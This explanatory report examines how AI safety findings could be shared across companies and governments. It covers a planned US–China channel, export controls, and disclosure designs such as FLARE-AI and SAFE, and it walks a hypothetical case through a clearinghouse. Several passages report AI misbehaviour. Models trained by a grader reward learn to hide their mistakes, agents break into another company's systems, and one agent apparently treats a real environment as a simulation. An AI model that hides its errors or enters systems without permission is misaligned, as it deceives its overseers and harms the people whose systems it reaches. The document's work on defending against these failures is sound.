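The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have been the promised November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither government is known to have announced a separate session for officials to work through the list of open questions, or to have said that the channel was operating. As of early December, the channel has probably been agreed but not yet set up. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

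Even a working channel would help only with some findings. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, the US government would have had an obvious reason to use the channel, provided that OpenAI had reported the break-in to US officials, which American law might not have required. The channel would be poorly suited to the hidden-mistakes fault, because that fault is not an incident. An official might also hesitate to contact a foreign government about a technical problem that had not yet hurt anyone.

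### Would anyone answer?

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008, but these have often failed when they were needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, before the defence hotline existed, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach someone with authority.

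Chinese officials may avoid hotline calls because they can't speak freely until their leaders have settled on a position. They may also see a hotline as a reward for good relations. In 2023, China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Both explanations suggest that an AI channel would be least reliable in a crisis.

An AI warning, unlike a crisis call, can help even if nobody replies. If a message says that certain agents are loose on the internet and lists the addresses they use, the recipient only has to read it, not negotiate. Washington and Moscow have had centres for exchanging written notices, staffed day and night, since the late 1980s. Most of the notices are routine, such as advance word of a missile test. In 2023 Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches. A channel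 that carries routine messages every week is probably more likely to work in an emergency, because somebody would notice if the messages stopped.

Governments have also shared safety technology with their enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The Americans gained from this because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed them. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

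In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared that decision with later ones. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years to secure Russia's nuclear material. But the United States did not share such locks with China in the 1990s, and after 2001 it gave Pakistan only limited help with nuclear security. Political relations explain part of this, but Ding argues that the technology mattered too. A government can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea, but sharing a complicated one takes long, close contact between experts, who have to reveal more about their own weapons and so need to trust one another. American and Russian scientists had built that trust, whereas cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying.

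Ding's explanation is hard to test because the cases are few and differ in so many ways, but it is still a useful guide for AI. The hidden-mistakes fault resembles the early locks. A could explain in a page or two that a certain reward teaches models to hide mistakes, and the recipient could check this alone. A sophisticated technique for training out the behaviour might require A's engineers to work beside the recipient's for months, which neither government seems likely to allow at present.

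### Accusations of copying

Trust between American and Chinese developers was already low when the two governments agreed on the channel. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to the commentary on the cargo ship. China responded but still took part in the talks later that month. Governments can apparently keep the distillation dispute separate from the talks, at least for a while.

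A company would find this harder. Suppose laboratory A suspects that a Chinese developer copied its model. If it did, the copy may also have learned to hide mistakes, which makes a warning more valuable, but A's managers will not want to help a company they believe has stolen from them. If the Chinese developer replies that its model has exactly the same fault, A may treat the reply as evidence of copying. Sending the warning to many companies at once, without requesting a reply, would avoid most of these problems.

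### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over these rules continued in Shenzhen. Days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by extending them to chips in other countries whose computing power Chinese organisations rent. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026), analysts say the new curbs could test the improvement in relations. Because officials handle the AI channel within their trade talks, a fight over chips could also delay a safety agreement.

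Export controls on technology are a more direct obstacle. American law can treat sending technical information abroad as an export, even by email, but it generally exempts published information. A researcher can therefore publish a finding, but might need a licence to send unpublished technical details privately to a Chinese company. Whether a warning needs a licence depends on its contents, and by the time a lawyer has worked that out, the warning may no longer be useful.

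China also controls exports of technology. Its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some kinds of AI since 2020, and exporting anything restricted requires a licence. The rules cover transfers through services and joint work as well as sales.

A Chinese team that wanted to warn Americans privately about the hidden-mistakes fault might therefore have to check whether its description of the training step revealed a restricted technology. If it did, applying for a licence could take up the days when the warning would be most useful.

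American rules, at least, make it easier to publish a finding than to share it with a few people. This does little harm in the case of the hidden-mistakes fault, because its discoverer could publish it. But an American researcher who wants to warn Chinese developers about an unfixed jailbreak before criminals find out has to do so privately, and the law gives that kind of sharing the least protection.

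## What would a shared disclosure system look like, step by step?

Nobody yet runs a system that sends urgent AI findings to every developer and government that needs them. Several groups have designed parts of one, each for a particular kind of finding.

### What each design is for

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, based on interviews with 66 experts. Finders, such as developers and outside testers, discover that a model can do something dangerous and report it to a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports. Defenders, mainly government agencies and AI companies, use the warning to prepare before the public hears of the capability.

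In one of the proposal's scenarios, a developer learns partway through training that its model can attack power grids and similar systems on its own. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result and tells the White House. Agencies then use the model to find and fix weak points. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little because the weak points were fixable and the defenders had a year to fix them.

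Other designs are meant for outsiders who find flaws in models already in use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a three-part proposal by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors. Researchers would report each flaw on a standard form, stating how to reproduce it and how often it appears. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules, and would pay for useful reports. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help, from suppliers of training data to app makers, and decide when to tell the public about the flaw.

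FLARE-AI, released in the summer of 2026, turns the standard form into working software. Longpre and colleagues built it after surveying 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which must go to the proper authorities instead. Only six fields are compulsory, whereas the longest form in the survey had 53 fields in total. The software suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses which of them get the report.

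A developer may still deny that a reported behaviour is a flaw. Cattell and colleagues proposed a scheme called coordinated flaw disclosure, in which each developer would state in advance what its model is for and which weaknesses it does not intend to fix. For example, the maker of a program that detects malicious files might promise to miss no more than one in ten. A researcher who showed that it missed three in ten would have a valid report. If the developer disagreed, an independent panel could examine the company's private data and rule on the dispute. Software would also rerun the failed examples on later models, because a flaw can come back.

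Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed their clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would have four functions:

- accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it has checked;
- grade every jailbreak on one scale;
- warn all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo;
- after the embargo, credit and pay the researcher, and publish statistics on how common jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

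The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is for incidents involving AI agents. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face among the drafters. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator becomes suspicious. They would also report some near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent had misidentified its environment as a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did in the PyPI incident.

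Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe the deadlines. A member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to send SAFE a confidential first report. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security and the law allow, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

If these deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and its preliminary account on 19 August. OpenAI's short public statements came before that second deadline, and its full technical report came a week after it. The confidential report would have made the most difference, because SAFE could have used it to warn other companies in July.

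### What exists so far

| Design | Built for | Status in early December 2026 | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Running | Every developer except its six members |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident | Public demo | SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers, which were not among those consulted |
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Flaws that outsiders find | Proposal | No members yet |
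| *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* | Dangerous capabilities | Proposal | Governments other than the US |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Flaws whose validity a developer may dispute | Proposal | No members yet |
| SAFE | Incidents involving agents | Draft open for comment | OpenAI and Anthropic; Google at the launch |
| Clearinghouse of Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Jailbreaks | Proposal | No members yet |

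When FLARE-AI opened, it delivered reports to only a few organisations, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They had earlier tried out some of the ideas behind coordinated flaw disclosure with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) mentioned talks about a pilot of the Disclosure Coordination Center, but nobody is known to have opened one.

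SAFE lacks the two companies whose agents did most to prompt it. Google was absent as well, according to Cawley (2026) in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance may not appeal to them because they keep their strongest models closed, while its website calls open models fundamental to security (Open Secure AI Alliance, *AI security has to be built in the open*). They are also planning their own standards authority, which would have its own rules on incidents. If both bodies open, an agent could cross from a member of one into the systems of a member of the other, and those two members would follow different rules.

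### Following one finding through the system

Suppose that a university group in Canada, rather than laboratory A, discovers the hidden-mistakes fault. The researchers train one copy of a freely available model with the suspect step, which rewards the model whenever an automatic grader approves its work, and another copy without it. In a sample of 1,000 mistakes from each copy, the first hides 18% and the second hides 3%. Four companies' public models behave like the first copy, and the group has no fix for the fault.

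The numbers are invented, but researchers are studying similar problems. For instance, *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) is about how safety penalties can select for concealed misbehaviour.

No existing design could handle this finding on its own. SAFE would not require a report, because no agent has entered anyone's system. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* says reports should leave out training techniques, since thieves might want them, but this finding is itself a training technique. The example therefore combines the designs, with a clearinghouse like Barton-Cooper and Gleave's at the centre and rules from the others where they fit.

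On Monday 1 March the group fills in the FLARE-AI form and sends it to the clearinghouse with its test, its results and a description of the training step. The report must show how often the flaw appears, a rule taken from the 2025 proposal. With 1,000 mistakes, chance would normally move a rate of 18% by no more than about 2.4 percentage points, so it does not explain the gap between the two copies. FLARE-AI has no central store of reports, so the clearinghouse must keep its own dated copy.

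The clearinghouse's staff then decide how urgent the report is. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests adapting a method from software security that sorts reports by the response they need, such as "track", "attend" or "act". This suits misalignment better than a severity score, because nobody can yet say how many injuries a habit of hiding mistakes will cause. The staff choose "act" because the four companies may soon train more models with the same step. None of the designs sets a deadline for this decision, but two working days would be reasonable, which means Wednesday 3 March.

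Independent replication has two parts. Cattell and colleagues' automatic checks could rerun the group's test on the public models within hours, which would confirm that the models hide mistakes but not that the training step is the cause. To test that, other researchers have to repeat the training experiment, and in this example two AI safety institutes agree to do so in two weeks. None of the designs covers who would pay for their computers or how many replications are enough. The institutes also need a large enough test, because with only 50 mistakes, a true rate of 18% could easily appear as anything from 7% to 29%.

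Should the clearinghouse warn anyone before the institutes finish? Let p be the chance that the finding is correct, F the cost of a false alarm, and D the harm done by waiting if the finding is correct. An early warning is worthwhile when

pD > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + D).

If the companies would waste 4 units on a false alarm, and a two-week delay would do 12 units of harm if the finding is right, the clearinghouse should warn them if it thinks the finding has more than a 25% chance of being right. The automatic checks have already supported part of the finding, so the staff send a warning marked "not yet replicated" on 4 March. The AI designs have no separate rules for provisional warnings, although the health regulations require governments to report some outbreaks before they know the cause.

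Choosing recipients is harder than usual. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the model named in a report. The Canadians can name four models, but they don't know who else uses the training step. None of the designs covers a flaw in a method whose users are unknown. The clearinghouse therefore writes to every company known to train large models, including those in China. It follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's rule of telling everyone at once, so that no company gets a head start on its rivals.

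Recipients also need to know what they may do with the warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for information its members exchange, including improving safeguards, designing tests and planning for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so they would not cover using a rival's report in advertising. The clearinghouse could adopt the same terms, but could not enforce them against a company that had never agreed to them. It should warn that company anyway, because criminals would gain little if the warning leaked.

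The next step is the embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would make it long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix, which doesn't help when no fix is known. The 2025 proposal would let the Disclosure Coordination Center set the period and consider requests for more time, but it has no special rule for flaws with no known fix. The clearinghouse therefore sets a fixed deadline, as CERT/CC does for software flaws, and allows 30 days from the first report. It doesn't extend the embargo merely because nobody has found a fix, since a company could make that request indefinitely.

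The clearinghouse also sends the warning to AI safety institutes abroad on 4 March. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would tell "relevant government entities" without specifying which countries. SAFE would let governments observe but not control its work, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* leaves the question of other countries to later research. Thurnherr's two questions are more helpful. The university's report contains no company secrets and would do little to speed up AI, so every institute could receive it.

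China is outside the institutes' network, and the planned US–China channel is for serious incidents, so the clearinghouse would need its own contact in the Chinese government. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses when an incident should go to other countries, but governments have not agreed on a common threshold.

By 18 March both institutes have reproduced the result, and the clearinghouse tells every recipient that the finding is confirmed. On 31 March the university group publishes its paper. The clearinghouse publishes a list showing which developers ran the test, which found the fault and which did not reply. This list goes further than what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing, which is statistics about jailbreaks. The clearinghouse also keeps some of the test questions private so that developers cannot train their models to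 pass.

On 30 May, 90 days after the first report, each developer says what it has changed. The 90-day deadline comes from SAFE, though SAFE applies it to incidents. The case stays open, and the clearinghouse tests each new model, as Cattell and colleagues suggest.

The group gets public credit and a payment from a fund that the developers support, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Its dated report protects it if a recipient's employee tries to publish first. No design settles the dispute if a company says it found the fault in January and kept quiet, but giving credit to the first to report, even if someone else knew earlier, would reward the behaviour the system needs. The institutes deserve credit as well, because scientists have little reason to spend two weeks repeating other people's work if nobody notices.

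A jailbreak that a filter can block would move through the same system quite differently:

| Step | Hidden-mistakes fault | Jailbreak that a filter can block |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Hours for the behaviour, weeks for the cause | Minutes or hours |
| Recipients | Every developer that might use the training step | Developers whose models fail the test |
| What they receive | The method, the test and the results | The full prompt, under strict secrecy |
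| Institutes abroad | The full report at once | A short notice at once, and the prompt only if they need it for testing |
| End of the embargo | A fixed date, with or without a cure | When the filter works, or at a deadline |
| After publication | Tests of every new model | Occasional tests to see whether the flaw has returned |

### Voluntary or compulsory?

The Canadian researchers wanted to report the fault, but a company that finds the same one may not want to. The designs differ on whether it should be required to report.

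*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, pesticides and dams. It found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims often need opposite rules. People are more open with an organisation that cannot punish them, but that organisation can't make a careless company change. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system.

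The best argument for voluntary sharing is that it lets people be candid. Engineers can pass on a vague worry that no law could have defined in advance, and many serious findings start that way. But the company with the most to hide has the least reason to volunteer, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still not members of SAFE.

A disclosure system can combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would require the most advanced developers to report dangerous capabilities, while outsiders could report voluntarily. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that European aviation law already combines both kinds of report with protection for the people who make them. For training faults, a narrow duty would be enough. A developer that had confirmed a serious fault in a widely used method would have to send the clearinghouse a description and a test within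 a few days, but could share weaker suspicions voluntarily. The law would have to define "confirmed" carefully, or companies could avoid the duty by never finishing their investigations.

### Who should run it?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* calls for a host with technical skill, trusted contacts, impartiality and very strong security. None of the obvious candidates clearly has all four.

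| Host | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Its members already exchange findings under agreed legal terms | It answers to the companies whose faults it would handle, and leaves others out |
| Security coordinator, such as CERT/CC | It has run embargoes for decades and can publish when a vendor objects | It knows software better than AI training, and foreign governments may distrust an American host |
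| Network of AI safety institutes | Its members can test models themselves | China does not belong, and members share only what they choose |
| United Nations body | It could include every country | Governments might take years to create it and then keep their most sensitive findings from it |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the nuclear notification convention and the International Health Regulations, which show that rival countries can join the same warning system. But governments wrote the convention only after Chernobyl and strengthened the regulations only after SARS. For the next few years, a security coordinator could receive reports and manage embargoes while the institutes replicated results. FLARE-AI is a starting point because it has involved CERT/CC from the beginning.

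A regulator would have the power to make companies answer. But Wei and Heim note that some regulators avoid asking for reports because a long list of incidents makes them look bad. NASA's pilot reporting system avoids this problem because NASA does not regulate airlines.

### Who may see what?

A central collection of training methods would attract spies and thieves. That is a good reason to collect as little as possible, and it explains why *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* would exclude model designs, datasets and training techniques. But a developer can't check its training for a fault if the warning leaves out which step causes it. A two-part report would resolve most of this conflict. The first part would go to every developer and describe the faulty step and the test. The second would contain the company's own records and go only to the people replicating the result.

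Removing the company's name does little to hide its identity because there are so few frontier developers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough for each to contain a reasonable number of reports. But categories for training faults might have to be so broad that readers would learn almost nothing from them.

### Safe harbor

Outside researchers need protection from the companies they test. Many companies' terms of use forbid automated data collection or reverse engineering, so the Canadians may have broken the rules by running their test 1,000 times. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke agreed rules of research. Those rules would not cover someone who harmed users or used a jailbreak to commit a crime, so developers would have less reason to worry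 about criminals calling themselves researchers.

Companies want protection as well. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests reducing the liability of firms that disclose near misses, or giving them credit with regulators. This would encourage reports, but if the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for serious carelessness by disclosing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, modelled on existing law, in which a company may get a lower penalty if it looks for violations systematically, discloses them promptly and corrects them. The arrangement can exclude serious cases and bad faith.

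The last condition, correcting the problem, doesn't work for the hidden-mistakes fault because nobody knows how to fix it. Even a company that reported it promptly would fail. The condition should instead require the company to limit the danger, for example by dropping the training step from new models and warning its customers. SAFE has no formal safe harbor. Its organisers are relying on the existing habit of sharing in computer security.

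### Who pays?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that its proposed coordinator would cost about $8 million a year, including $6 million for fifteen staff. The office would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at $8,000 to $80,000 each. The estimate does not include the cost of retraining models to replicate a result.

Government money would make the coordinator less dependent on the companies it deals with, but expose it to one country's budget disputes, like those that nearly interrupted the catalogue of software flaws in 2025. A charge on developers might be steadier, and $8 million is very little to companies of this size, but funders tend to expect influence. The charge would be safer if the law or a long contract fixed it in advance, so that a company could not stop paying after an embarrassing report.

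### What if a member withholds a finding?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* calls for penalties when developers fail to report or report inaccurately, and for some way to verify compliance, but leaves the details open. SAFE prioritizes learning over enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is voluntary, so a member that doesn't report a finding violates no commitment.

If laboratory B withholds a finding, the other laboratories should still send it safety warnings. Cutting B off is the natural punishment in a repeated game, but it would leave B's customers in danger, and B's accidents could still hurt everyone else. The system should instead take away something less important, such as B's vote on the rules or its access to shared test data, and publish the reason. A government could also refuse to buy B's models.

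The system fails if nobody notices when a company withholds a finding. Evaluators with access to the company's staff and records have the best chance of noticing, but they can report it only if their contracts let them tell the clearinghouse. Governments can withhold findings too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out criteria for grading countries, including whether their reporting rules cover near misses and whether institutions have formal arrangements for sharing the reports they receive. A poor grade would have no legal force, but it would show other governments which countries' lack of reports should worry them.

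### Floods of trivial reports

A system that accepts every report may receive more than its staff can read, especially when AI can write the reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that companies may report too much if they fear being punished for reporting too little. It cites the American hotline for child abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it gets.

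If the clearinghouse received 20,000 reports a year but had staff to review only 1,000, software would have to reject or merge the other 95%. This may be possible for jailbreaks, because software can test each one and group those that work in the same way. Claims about training are much harder to filter, so the clearinghouse should require evidence of how often the fault appears and keep some experts free to read those claims.

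*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* also suggests giving trusted reporters an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. That would save time, but outsiders found several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, and some of those outsiders might not have qualified for a signature. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of reports from people without one.

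### Leaks

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking, a warning to five recipients leaks about 5% of the time, and a warning to 40 leaks about 33% of the time:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33.

The risk of a leak is a strong reason to send the prompt for an unfixed jailbreak to very few people. For the hidden-mistakes fault, a leak would mostly bring publication forward by a few weeks. The clearinghouse should therefore use the disclosure ladder to decide how widely to share each report.

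FLARE-AI reduces the risk by storing nothing centrally, so a thief cannot steal the whole collection at once. But this also means nobody can search old reports for patterns. A clearinghouse could keep the descriptions for such searches and delete dangerous prompts once the developers had fixed the flaw.

### Capture by large companies

The largest developers would have many ways to shape the system. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan, they would help write the scale for grading jailbreaks and pay for the rewards. Longpre and colleagues concede that large organisations may benefit more from machine-readable reports, because smaller ones have fewer engineers to connect their systems. If the big companies also sat on the board, they could classify their own faults as minor and make the rules too expensive for new competitors to follow.

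Developers need a say in the grading because they know their models best. An independent panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose could hear appeals and publish its reasons. The clearinghouse should also send free warnings to nonmember developers. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. That safeguard matters for SAFE's own supporters too, because many sell chips, security products or open models and would gain if closed models looked unsafe.

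### When sharing triggers a legal duty

The university's warning shows how the Frontier Model Forum's fear about reporting duties might come true. A company that runs the Canadians' test may find a case of deception that California's law requires it to report, so its lawyers may prefer that it not run the test.

Lawmakers could reduce this fear by specifying that sending or receiving a warning does not by itself trigger a reporting deadline, and that nobody may use the warning as evidence against the company. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is already not an admission of wrongdoing.

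The protection should not extend to the facts behind the warning. If a company's model has injured someone, the company should still have to report the injury, and the victim should still be able to sue. Otherwise a company could hide an accident from the authorities by telling its competitors about it in confidence.
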